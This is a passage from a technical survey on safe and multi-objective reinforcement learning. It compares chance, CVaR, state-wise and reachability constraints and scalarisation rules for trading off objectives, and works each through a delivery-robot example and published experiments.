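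So replacing a chance constraint by the tighter limit on expected unsafe steps is safe but may cost reward. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss. If $P^\star$ is the best value under the chance constraint and $\hat P$ the best value under the tighter limit, then for runs of $H$ steps

$$\hat P \;\le\; P^\star \;\le\; \hat P + \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{H-1}{H},$$

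where $\hat\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier on the average share of unsafe steps. The upper bound holds because a policy that stays safe throughout a run with probability $1-\delta$ also spends at least a share $1-\delta$ of its time in safe states. The gap looks small when $\delta$ is small, but Chen and colleagues caution that $\hat\lambda$ depends on $\delta$ and measures how hard the limit is to meet.

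The distinction between chance constraints and expected-cost constraints disappears in the common case where reaching a bad state ends the run. As *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the probability of reaching a bad state is then an expected cost, with a cost of 1 on arrival, so the convex polytope from the beginning applies unchanged. If the run continues, one can add a flag to the state that records whether a violation has occurred and assign a cost only to the first. A weakness of chance constraints is therefore that they don't count later violations in the same run.

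Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. Their theory covers chance constraints directly, but learning tended to stall when they used the exact signal, which only shows whether a whole run was safe. They therefore used a smoothed form of the tighter limit, which assigns a cost of $1-\delta/H$ to an unsafe step and at most zero to a safe one. In a squatting task, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. Over five random seeds, their method was safer than a standard Lagrangian method and earned a very similar reward. Ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, though they saw no way to know the right penalty beforehand. The drone avoided moving obstacles in the real world.

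Discounting weakens the guarantee because it gives late violations less weight. Mestres and colleagues derive the factor by which the permitted risk grows. For the humanoid, whose runs last 500 steps, that factor would be about 30 at a typical discount rate of 0.99, so a nominal risk limit of 0.01 would guarantee only that the risk stays below 0.30. Tightening the limit by the same factor restores the guarantee. They also acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the theory's conditions on step sizes and the number of sample runs.

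### The worst outcomes

None of these limits distinguishes a scratch from a wreck unless the costs do, and even then an average can hide the wreck. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of runs. For the worst share $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(C) = \min_{\nu}\Bigl\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(C-\nu, 0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the threshold where the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it.

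A limit on CVaR implies the same limit on the average cost, since the average over the worst runs is at least the average over all runs. It also implies that at most a share $q$ of runs exceed the limit. The reverse does not hold in either case. Route M has an average cost of 0.05, but its worst half of days averages 0.10. A policy with a cost of 100 in 1% of runs and 0 in the rest exceeds any limit below 20 in only 1% of runs, but its worst 5% of runs average 20.

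When the cost is always 0 or 1, CVaR adds little. The mean of the worst half is twice the collision risk, as long as that risk is at most one half, so the fourth row of the table is equivalent to an average limit of 0.025. The robot may drive F on an eighth of days, but it makes the most deliveries by mixing M and P. Neither this limit nor the bound at every visited state is stricter than the other, because CVaR allows some F but not M every day, and the bound at every state allows M every day but no F.

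CVaR is more useful where losses vary in size. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the examples of portfolio losses, treatment side effects and stock shortages during rare surges in demand.

### Putting the budget in the state

To keep every run within a budget, the agent has to know how much it has used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state. Leaving out discounting, it starts at $z_1 = \tau$ and follows

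$$z_{h+1} = z_h - c_h.$$

The agent receives its usual reward while $z_h$ is at least zero, and a large fixed penalty instead of the reward once $z_h$ is negative. A fixed penalty works here, unlike in the previous section, because the state now records what has happened in the run. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy without a Lagrange multiplier.

If the penalty were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite loss would stay within the budget with probability one, but in practice the penalty must be finite. On a double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with extreme costs, but some of these runs reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

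Their test with a simulated point robot shows how weak a limit on average cost can be. The robot had to reach a goal near an unsafe region, with a cost budget of 20 per run. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is a standard method for limiting average cost, while the CVaR method limited the mean cost of the worst 1% of runs. The last two columns give the costs that 90% and 99% of runs did not exceed.

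| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90% of runs | 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| CVaR | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0 | 33.02 |
| Sauté | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The unconstrained method already met the average limit because Sootla and colleagues had set the budget near its average cost. CPO therefore had nothing to correct and did not remove the high-cost runs. The CVaR method removed most of them but missed its target, because the worst 1% of its runs had an average cost of at least 33. Sauté's lower score is well within the spread between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5. These figures come from training, but in separate tests of the trained policies, a few Sauté runs broke the budget.

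A single policy can also work for many budgets, since the budget is the starting value of $z$. However, the method adds one state variable for each constraint and does nothing special to prevent violations during training.

A constraint that must hold with probability one is still weak if the budget is generous. Suppose the delivery robot may have at most one collision a week. If it drives F until the first collision and S for the rest of the week, it will never exceed the budget, but it will have a collision in 79% of weeks.

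### Bounding the worst step

Some requirements apply at each moment rather than to a total. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only above a stable surface. Handling a separate constraint for every step would take too much computation, so the paper's method, SCPO, limits the expected *maximum* cost in a run. It includes the highest cost so far in the state and counts only increases above that value. For costs of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the increases are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the maximum of 0.5. Existing methods for cumulative costs can then limit the expected sum of these increases.

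A limit on the expected maximum cost implies the same limit on the expected cost at each step, but it still applies to an average over runs. The delivery robot can drive F on a quarter of days and have an expected maximum of exactly 0.05, so SCPO's state-wise constraint would not ban F. Zhao and colleagues say that violations remain possible in deployment and recommend a separate safety monitor. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a successor to SCPO, aims for limits that hold with high probability.

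In one simulation, a point robot moved to a goal among four pillars. SCPO's average cost per episode was 0.0064, against 0.5523 for CPO, and its return was slightly lower, at 2.54 against 2.57. With eight pillars, SCPO's cost was 0.26 against 0.57 for CPO, and its return was 2.42 against 2.64. Each result is an average over only two random seeds.

The experiment sets every limit to zero. If costs can't be negative, their average can be zero only when the cost is zero with probability one. CPO and SCPO therefore have the same set of safe policies at this limit, and the experiment compares how closely the two algorithms approach that set. No policy can go below a limit of zero, so Slater's condition fails and the theorem on zero duality gaps no longer applies.

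### States from which safety can still be kept

A state can satisfy a hard constraint even though no policy can avoid violating it later. Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and can reduce its speed by 1 metre per step before each move. If it starts 4 metres away at a speed of 3 metres per step, full braking takes it to 2 metres and then to 1, where it can stop. If it starts 3 metres away at the same speed, full braking takes it to 1 metre and then to the wall. Both starting states satisfy the constraint, but only the first is feasible, meaning that some policy can keep satisfying the constraint from there on.

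Reachability analysis, a technique from control theory, finds the feasible states. Let $g(s)$ be positive where a state breaks the rule and zero or negative elsewhere. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety value that records the worst violation along the future path under the best possible policy,

$$V_g^\star(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} g(s_t), \qquad V_g^\star(s) = \max\Bigl\{g(s),\; \min_a V_g^\star(s')\Bigr\},$$

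where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The second equation lets an algorithm learn the value step by step, as with ordinary rewards. A state is feasible if $V_g^\star(s) \le 0$. With $g$ equal to 1 minus the distance, the vehicle's value is 0 at 4 metres and 1 at 3 metres.

One method maximises reward from feasible starting states while keeping the worst future constraint violation at or below zero. From infeasible states, it only tries to make that violation small. The policy needs to take the most cautious action only at the edge of the feasible region, which leaves room for trade-offs inside it. Methods that rely on hand-designed safety functions often treat too much of the region as forbidden, which lowers performance.

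If a constraint must hold from every starting state, each state needs its own multiplier, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a continuous state space has infinitely many such constraints. Yu, Ma and colleagues make the multiplier a function of the state and cap it, because it would otherwise grow without bound in states from which a violation is unavoidable.

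A newer difficulty is that the safe actions may fall into separate groups. A drone facing an obstacle may pass on the left or the right, but a policy that draws actions from a single bell curve can average the two and fly straight ahead. Li, Kim and Herbert use a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise and can represent both options. On a drone task of this kind, the trained model passed on either side from almost the same starting point. On three flight-control tasks, it performed best or nearly best and rarely mistook unsafe states for safe ones. On two speed-limit tasks for simulated robots, it had the lowest measured level of safety violations of all the methods compared. They don't claim that the trained policy is guaranteed to be safe, because it relies on learned estimates of which actions are safe.

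Both methods assume that an action's result is certain, but on the delivery robot's roads it isn't. If every route carried some risk, no state would be feasible.

### Irreversible harm

Limits on an average suit quantities that good runs can offset, such as energy use or wear. They are poorly suited to irreversible harm, because later safe runs do not undo a fatal crash. If some action is certain to avoid the harm, a bound that holds with probability one is the natural choice, and reachability analysis can determine how long the agent can wait before taking that action. Wachi and colleagues note that such bounds usually reduce reward. For the delivery robot, the maximum falls from six deliveries a day to two.

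If some risk is unavoidable, a chance constraint is more realistic, as long as it covers the whole period the owner cares about. Route P has a collision risk of 0.01 a day, but over a year of daily driving the chance of at least one collision is 0.97. Keeping the yearly risk to 0.05 would require a daily risk of about 0.00014, which for this robot means driving S on nearly every day. A chance constraint also counts all accidents equally, so if some are far worse than others, the owner would need a limit on CVaR as well.

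## How is a trade-off between objectives expressed?

Safety limits determine which policies are safe, but they usually leave a Pareto front of safe policies. To pick one, the robot's owner needs a rule for trading deliveries against battery charge. Some rules can never pick certain policies on the front, whatever weights the owner supplies. Others can pick any policy on the front but are hard to control, because a tiny change in a weight leads to a policy far away on the front.

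The table shows which policy each common rule selects for the robot when both objectives have equal weight and the average collision risk may be at most 0.05. $V_i$ is the policy's value on objective $i$, and $V_i^\star$ is the best value that any safe policy reaches on that objective. The best values are 6 deliveries, reached by M, and 8 units of battery, reached by S.

| Rule | What it picks | Fixed route | Random mixture |
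|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | largest $\sum_i w_i V_i$ | S | (4, 7) |
| Tchebycheff | smallest $\max_i w_i (V_i^\star - V_i)$ | P | (4.33, 6.33) |
| Max-min | largest $\min_i V_i$ | M or P | (5, 5) |
| Threshold | most deliveries with at least 5 units of battery | P | (5, 5) |
| Lexicographic, deliveries first | most deliveries, then most battery | M | M |
| Lexicographic, safety first | least risk, then most deliveries | S | S |

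### Weighted sums

Weighted sums are popular because any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise them. The weighted sum of the rewards at each step is itself a reward.

If the agent may randomise, weighted sums can in principle reach the whole safe front. The safe value set is then a convex polytope, so at any Pareto-optimal point a straight line (a plane, with three objectives) can touch the set with all of it on one side. The line's slope gives positive weights under which no safe policy scores higher. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, credit Lu and colleagues (2022) with this result for problems without limits. The argument depends only on the shape of the set, so it still holds with limits on expected cost.

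Setting the weights gives limited control over which point on the front the algorithm returns. For the robot, a delivery weight below 1/3 gives S, a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 gives (4, 7), and a higher weight gives M. Every other point on the front maximises the weighted sum only at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where all the points along one edge tie. An owner who wants (5, 5) has to set the weight to 2/3, and the algorithm may then return M, (4, 7) or any point between them. Qiu and colleagues therefore describe weighted sums as less controllable in some situations, even for randomised policies.

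If the robot must keep to one route, the set of values is no longer convex, and some policies can't be reached with any weight. With a weight of $w$ on deliveries, the routes score $3 + 3w$ (M), $5 - 2w$ (P) and $8 - 6w$ (S). P beats S only if $w$ is above 3/4 and beats M only if $w$ is below 2/5, so no weight makes P the best route, although P is on the safe front. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* that weighted sums miss every solution on the non-convex parts of a front.

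### Shortfalls from the best safe values

The Tchebycheff rule multiplies a policy's shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight, then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. M falls short of the best safe values by (0, 5), P by (3, 3) and S by (4, 0). With weights of 1/2 each, their largest weighted shortfalls are 2.5, 1.5 and 2, so the rule selects P. It also selects P for any other delivery weight between 3/7 and 5/8.

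This rule doesn't need convexity. To reach a given policy, the owner makes each weight inversely proportional to that policy's shortfall, which makes the weighted shortfalls equal. Any policy with a lower score would then have to be better on every objective. For (5, 5), the shortfalls are 1 and 3, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

However, the rule can return a policy that is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on *every* objective. Suppose a fifth safe route also made 3 deliveries but saved 6 units of battery. It would dominate P, yet both would score 1.5 because the score depends only on the largest shortfall, so the rule could return P. As Lin and colleagues note, a policy is always Pareto-optimal if no other policy ties with it for the lowest score.

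The choice of policy also depends on measuring the shortfalls from the best *safe* values. If the owner measured them from F's 10 deliveries, which no safe policy can reach, M would score 2.5, P 3.5 and S 4, and with equal weights the owner would pick M instead of P. The best safe values aren't known at the start, so the algorithm has to find them by solving one extra constrained problem for each objective.

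Another difficulty is that the score has a kink wherever the largest shortfall switches from one objective to another. For convex problems, Lin and colleagues put the cost of such kinks at about $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, against $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth function. Their remedy is the smooth Tchebycheff score, which Li and colleagues adapted to safe policies:

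$$\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(V_i^\star + \iota - V_i)}{\mu}\right).$$

The small constant $\iota$ keeps every shortfall positive, and $\mu$ sets the amount of smoothing. The score exceeds the largest weighted shortfall by at most $\mu \log m$, so a small $\mu$ gives nearly the original rule. A large $\mu$ makes the rule behave nearly like a weighted sum and miss the same policies. For the fixed routes with equal weights and a negligible $\iota$, the rule picks P at $\mu = 0.5$ but S at $\mu = 1$. At $\mu = 5$, no preference vector picks P.

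Li and colleagues prove that, when policies can be randomised, the policies that minimise the score for some strictly positive preference vector are exactly the safe Pareto-optimal policies, whatever the amount of smoothing $\mu > 0$. A minimiser must be Pareto-optimal because, if a safe policy dominated it, none of that policy's exponential terms would be larger and at least one would be smaller, so its score would be lower.

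For the other direction, take a safe Pareto-optimal policy with values $v$. Because the safe value set is a convex polytope, $v$ maximises a weighted sum with some positive weights $a$. The proof chooses the preference vector so that

$$w_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(V_i^\star + \iota - v_i)}{\mu}\right) = k\,a_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The left side grows from zero without bound as $w_i$ grows, so each $k$ fixes all the weights, and exactly one $k$ makes them add up to one. With these weights, the score changes fastest at $v$ in the direction $a$, which is at right angles to the line that touches the set there. The score is convex, so no point on that line has a lower score than $v$. Points below the line have higher scores than $v$, because raising any value lowers the score. For the robot's (5, 5) and $\mu = 1$, these steps give a delivery weight of about 0.705.

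Li and colleagues also prove that all minimisers for a given positive preference vector have the same values, so a tie between minimisers no longer affects the values the owner gets. If two minimisers had different values, an even blend of their occupancy measures would also be safe, and the curvature of the score would make the blend strictly better. The only exception would be if their weighted shortfalls all differed by the same amount, because the score has no curvature in that direction. But then their scores would differ, so they couldn't both be minimisers.

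Neither Tchebycheff score is a sum of rewards over steps, so ordinary algorithms can't maximise it directly. Qiu and colleagues get around this with the identity

$$\max_i\, w_i (V_i^\star - V_i) = \max_{y} \sum_i y_i\, w_i (V_i^\star - V_i),$$

where $y$ is a second set of non-negative weights that add up to one. For a fixed $y$, the policy has an ordinary weighted sum to maximise. The algorithm then shifts $y$ towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall and repeats.

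### Raising the worst objective

Max-min makes the smallest value as large as possible. It needs no preference vector, and if the front contains a point where all values are equal, it picks that point. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, intend it for objectives of the same kind, such as waiting times on different roads. Deliveries and battery charge are different kinds of objective, so the max-min choice depends on the units used. If the owner measured charge in units half as large, M would become (6, 6), and the choice would move from (5, 5) to M.

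Their method combines max-min with limits on expected cost. The dual problem has an opponent who sets weights $y$ on the objectives as well as Lagrange multipliers $\lambda$ on the costs:

$$\min_{y,\;\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; \sum_i y_i V^r_i(\pi) - \sum_j \lambda_j \bigl(V^c_j(\pi) - \tau_j\bigr).$$

For the robot, the opponent's best choice is $y = (2/3, 1/3)$ and $\lambda = 20$. F, M and S then each score 4 after the penalty. The risk allowance adds $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, so the total is 5, the best achievable minimum. The three-way tie isn't enough to determine the policy, which is to drive F on 1/8 of days, M on 1/2 and S on 3/8.

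Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had met the same problem without constraints and broken the ties with an entropy bonus. The 2026 method does the same. For given $y$ and $\lambda$, the best policy's action probabilities are again proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus and

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i y_i r_i(s,a) - \sum_j \lambda_j c_j(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'), \qquad v(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}.$$

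The opponent's problem is now to minimise $\sum_s \rho(s) v(s) + \sum_j \lambda_j \tau_j$, which is a convex function of $y$ and $\lambda$. Its gradient is simple. The slope in $y_i$ is the current policy's value on objective $i$, and the slope in $\lambda_j$ is the unused part of limit $j$. Each round therefore solves the equations above for the current weights and evaluates the resulting policy. It then changes the multipliers by the usual primal-dual step and the weights on the objectives by

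$$y \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\bigl[\,y - \eta\, V^r(\pi)\bigr].$$

$\mathrm{Proj}$ finds the nearest set of non-negative weights that add up to one. Subtracting the values lowers the weights of the highest-value objectives most, so weight shifts to the objective with the lowest value.

Park and colleagues prove that the weights and multipliers approach their best values geometrically. If $x_k$ stands for $y$ and $\lambda$ together after $k$ rounds, $x^\star$ for their best values and $\epsilon$ for the error in $Q$, then

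$$\|x_k - x^\star\| \le \Bigl(1 - \frac{\sigma}{\kappa}\Bigr)^{k} \|x_0 - x^\star\| + O(\epsilon),$$

where $\kappa$ bounds how fast the gradient can change, $\sigma$ is the smallest curvature of the dual function and the step size is $1/\kappa$. Since the entropy bonus ties the policy to the weights, the final policy also settles down, whereas the plain primal-dual method can keep cycling.

The bonus lowers the achievable minimum by at most $\alpha \log|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$, which favours a small $\alpha$. However, $\kappa$ is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so a small $\alpha$ also means small steps. On small random problems with known optima, the error was 0.061 at $\alpha = 0.1$, fell to 0.004 at 0.03 and rose to 0.021 at 0.001. Constrained learning that maximised the average of the objectives had an error of 0.657.

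The proof requires a strictly safe policy and finitely many states and actions. It also requires some visited state in which the actions' effects on the objectives and costs vary in every direction. Such a state must have at least one more action than the total number of objectives and constraints, so a problem with 16 objectives and one constraint needs at least 18 actions there. The paper analyses problems without such a state separately.

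The larger tests used neural networks. The table lists the total cost, then the return on the worst objective, averaged over five random seeds. The unconstrained method comes from *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025), which treats max-min as a two-player game.

| Task and cost limit | Constrained max-min | Constrained average | Unconstrained max-min |
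|---|---|---|---|
| Building heating, 180 | 178.7; 639.8 | 171.4; 620.9 | 276.9; 664.3 |
| Locomotion, 50 | 28.3; 92.2 | 47.8; 83.0 | 620.7; 101.3 |
| Traffic lights, 70,000 | 69,147; −25,229 | 67,887; −27,830 | 88,748; −19,700 |

In the building task, the agent heated and cooled 23 zones on the bottom, middle and top floors of a simulated building. The objectives were comfort on each group of floors, and the constraint was a limit on power use. When Park and colleagues stopped updating $y$, comfort in the worst group fell to 626.7. When they stopped updating $\lambda$ instead, power use rose to 200.7, well above the limit.

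The locomotion task rewarded a four-legged robot for speed in two directions, with friction slowing one of them, and limited its energy use. The new method left almost half of the energy allowance unused, although policies that used more energy did better on the worst objective, so it probably did not find the best policy within the limit. The traffic task had 16 objectives, one for the waiting time in each lane of an intersection, and limited carbon dioxide emissions. This limit lengthened the wait in the worst lane, which was 25,229 under constrained max-min and 20,434 under an unconstrained learner that maximised the average. But when a constrained learner maximised the average, the wait in the worst lane was slightly longer than under random signals.

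### Between the total and the minimum

Max-min gives up any amount on the better objectives for a small gain on the worst. A plain sum, which welfare economists call utilitarian, ignores how the values are spread. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a compromise, the generalised Gini welfare function:

$$\sum_i \omega_i V_{(i)}, \qquad V_{(1)} \le V_{(2)} \le \dots \le V_{(m)}, \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots > \omega_m > 0.$$

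The function sorts the values and gives the lowest one the largest weight, so moving a small amount from a higher value to a lower one raises the score. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the robot's (5, 5) scores 5 and (4, 7) scores 4.9. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, (5, 5) still scores 5, but (4, 7) scores 5.2. Because the function sorts the values, it treats the objectives as interchangeable, which suits people or traffic lanes better than deliveries and battery charge.

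Siddique and colleagues prove that the fairest policy by this measure always belongs to the set that weighted sums can reach. That policy may lie in the middle of an edge, as (5, 5) does, and a learner that keeps only the deterministic policies at the corners will then miss it. Siddique and colleagues also show that randomised policies can be fairer than deterministic ones. In simulations of species conservation and resource gathering, their version with randomised policies had the highest welfare scores.

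Proportional fairness avoids the problem of units by comparing percentages. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a value vector $v$ such that, for every other achievable $v'$,

$$\sum_i a_i\, \frac{v'_i - v_i}{v_i} \le 0,$$

where the $a_i$ are positive weights. For randomised policies and positive values, this amounts to maximising $\sum_i a_i \log v_i$. With equal weights, the robot's choice is (4, 7). Moving to (5, 5) would raise deliveries by 25% but cut the battery saving by 29%. Measuring charge in other units changes neither percentage.

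Zhou and colleagues treat proportional fairness, max-min and thresholds all as convex problems over the achievable values. With exact gradients, their algorithm's error shrinks at a rate of nearly $1/T$ over $T$ iterations. They add a small constant to every value so that the logarithm in proportional fairness stays finite when a value is zero, but this brings back a slight dependence on units.

### Thresholds and strict priorities

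An owner who finds weights unnatural can set a minimum for every objective except one:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} V_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge b_i \;\text{ for } i = 2, \dots, m.$$

Thresholds can select any safe Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or stochastic. If each $b_i$ equals the desired policy's value on objective $i$, any safe policy that met the thresholds and did better on the first objective would dominate the desired policy. But a threshold can be impossible to meet, such as 9 units of battery for the robot. The rule can also return a dominated policy when two policies tie on the first objective. In a learning algorithm, each threshold acts as another limit and needs its own multiplier.

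Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives by priority. It keeps only the policies that are best on the first objective, then the best of those on the second, and so on. Within the robot's risk limit, putting deliveries first gives M and putting battery first gives S. Two objectives have only these two orders, so lexicographic ordering cannot select any other policy on the front.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of algorithms for lexicographic orders. One family learns a separate action value for each reward. In each state it keeps the actions whose first value is within a tolerance of the best, then narrows these down by the second value, and so on. It provably converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the problem is finite and the tolerance is smaller than any gap between two actions' values. The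 designer usually can't know these gaps. With a larger tolerance $\delta$, the eventual loss on each of the two most important rewards is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

Methods in the other family change the policy directly. They maximise the first reward, record the level reached, and then maximise the second reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the first near that level. Using different step sizes allows the stages to run at once.

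A natural use of lexicographic ordering is to put safety first, but this differs from setting a limit on risk. A limit stops mattering once the policy meets it, while a safety-first lexicographic agent gives up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk. Suppose only F and M were available and the owner accepted a risk of up to 0.20. The agent would still pick M for its lower risk, although F is within the limit and better on both objectives. The chosen policy therefore need not be safe Pareto-optimal.

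A tolerance on the first objective narrows the difference. With S open, the lowest possible risk is zero, so a tolerance of 0.05 on the policy's total risk matches the owner's limit. If S closed, the lowest possible risk would be P's 0.01, and the same tolerance would allow 0.06. Skalse and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage for designers who don't know in advance how safe a policy can be. They don't guarantee safety during learning.

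Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic methods with three constrained algorithms in three simulated environments. In a cart environment with a safe zone, their value-based method earned the most reward of the safer methods. In a grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest but earned no reward, while their policy-based methods earned the most and were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms. At a busy road intersection, every method collided about as often as a random driver, but the lexicographic agents learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, though with a real car it might be better not to drive at all.

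### Scoring the average run or averaging the scores

All the rules above score a policy's *average* returns. One can also score each run and average the scores. If $G$ is the vector of returns from one run and $u$ the scoring function, the two criteria are

$$u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G]\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(G)\bigr].$$

The two criteria agree when $u$ is a weighted sum, but not when it is curved or kinked. When $u$ is the minimum, the second criterion is never larger than the first.

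Suppose each of the robot's routes always yields the deliveries and battery saving listed for it. The max-min policy averages (5, 5), but the smaller of the two returns is 4 on days with F, 3 with M and 2 with S, which averages only 2.75. An owner who needs both goods every day would do better with P on about 79% of days and F on the rest, for an average daily minimum of 3.21. That policy's average returns are about (4.5, 4.8), which (5, 5) dominates. The policy with the best average daily minimum may therefore not be on the safe front, because the front is defined by comparing average returns.

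Park and colleagues use the first criterion. They describe earlier methods, which maximise a lower bound on the second, as optimising a proxy. That description is apt for a city that judges a traffic controller by long-run waiting times, but for a patient who receives one course of treatment, the average over runs would be the proxy.

Scoring whole runs can also make the best action depend on what has already happened. In an example by Siddique and colleagues, an agent has collected (10, 0) and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If their welfare function, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, counts only future rewards, the first option scores 2 and the second scores 5. Over the whole run, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the first option is better. To make this choice, the agent needs the running total of each objective in its state, much as it needs the remaining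 budget to keep every run within a cost limit.

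## How does training improve several objectives without breaking a limit?

A scoring rule defines the policy the owner wants, and training has to find it. In large problems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters in many small steps. Policy-gradient methods choose each step by estimating the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the expected return fastest. This makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average in that state, and less likely if it turned out worse. Most of these methods also keep each new policy close to the current one, because the gradient estimate is unreliable farther away.

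An agent with several objectives has a separate gradient for each. Following the gradient for one objective can lower the return on another or push a cost over its limit.

### When gradients conflict

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$. A small parameter step $\Delta$ changes that objective by about the dot product $g_i^\top \Delta$. Kim and colleagues define a gradient conflict as a step that makes this product negative for at least one objective. Gu and colleagues use the term for a pair of objectives with $g_i^\top g_j < 0$. In that case, a small step along either gradient alone lowers the other objective, though some other step may raise both.

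The delivery robot has such a conflict from the first training step. Suppose it starts by driving its four routes equally often, and training adjusts one number per route, where a higher number makes the route more likely. Each entry of a gradient is the route's share of days, 1/4, times the difference between the route's value and the robot's average. For deliveries, which average 5.25, the entries for F, M, P and S are about (1.19, 0.19, −0.56, −0.81). For battery saved, which averages 5, they are (−0.25, −0.5, 0, 0.75). The dot product of the two gradients is −1, and a step along their sum would raise deliveries but slightly lower the battery saving.

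Suppose a policy has two parameters and the gradients of its two objectives are $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. A step along their average, $(1.6, 0.3)$, changes the second objective by $-0.8 \times 1.6 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = -1.1$, because the first gradient is four times as long as the second and dominates the average.

The sign is reversed for a cost, since a lower cost is better. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a conflict between reward and cost when their gradients have a positive product, because a step that raises the reward then also raises the cost. Such a step is harmless when the cost is far below the limit, but it can push the cost over the limit when the two are close.

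Two earlier algorithms dealt with this problem for a single reward. CPO, which failed to remove the high-cost runs in the Sauté experiment, replaces each cost with a linear approximation near the current policy. It looks for the best step that keeps the approximate cost within the limit, then checks progressively shorter versions of that step. CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, is simpler. It follows the reward gradient while every cost is within its limit, and otherwise follows the gradient that lowers a cost exceeding its limit. Neither algorithm has Lagrange multipliers to adjust. CR-MOPO and CoMOGA extend these ideas to several objectives.

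### CR-MOPO: helping the worst-served objective

Gu and colleagues' algorithm, constraint-rectified multi-objective policy optimisation (CR-MOPO), starts each round by estimating, for every objective and every cost, the expected total that follows each action. If all the estimated costs are within their limits, allowing a small tolerance $\beta$, the algorithm takes a step that favours the objective with the least to gain. Otherwise, like CRPO, it picks any cost that is too high and takes a step to reduce it, and the objectives don't affect that step.

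When the limits hold, the direction $d$ solves

$$\max_d \left\{ \min_i\, w_i\, g_i^\top d \;-\; \frac{\psi_1}{2}\, d^\top H d \;-\; \frac{\psi_2}{2}\, \|d - v_0\|^2 \right\}, \qquad v_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i .$$

The first term is the smallest weighted improvement. In the second term, the matrix $H$ measures how much changing the parameters alters the action probabilities, so this term discourages large changes in the policy. The third term keeps the direction close to $v_0$, the weighted average of the gradients.

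In the two-parameter example, with equal weights and $H$ set to the identity matrix, the result depends on $\psi_2$. At $\psi_1 = \psi_2 = 1$, the direction is (0.6, 0.3), which still lowers the second objective by 0.3. If $\psi_2$ is 0.1, the direction is about (0.03, 0.27), and both objectives rise by about 0.13. The second objective starts to rise once $\psi_2$ falls below about 0.45. CR-MOPO therefore reduces conflicts but doesn't always avoid them. Gu and colleagues consider CR-MOPO better than LP3 in that it has no multipliers to tune, but $\psi_2$ is also a setting that affects the result.

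When the first term makes two weighted improvements equal, the objective with the larger weight improves less. The pull towards $v_0$ has the opposite effect, so a low $\psi_2$ avoids conflict but follows the owner's preferences less faithfully.

Noise can also bias the step. The algorithm computes the weights on the gradients from the same noisy data as the gradients themselves, so the errors can reinforce each other. Gu and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging the weights over successive rounds.

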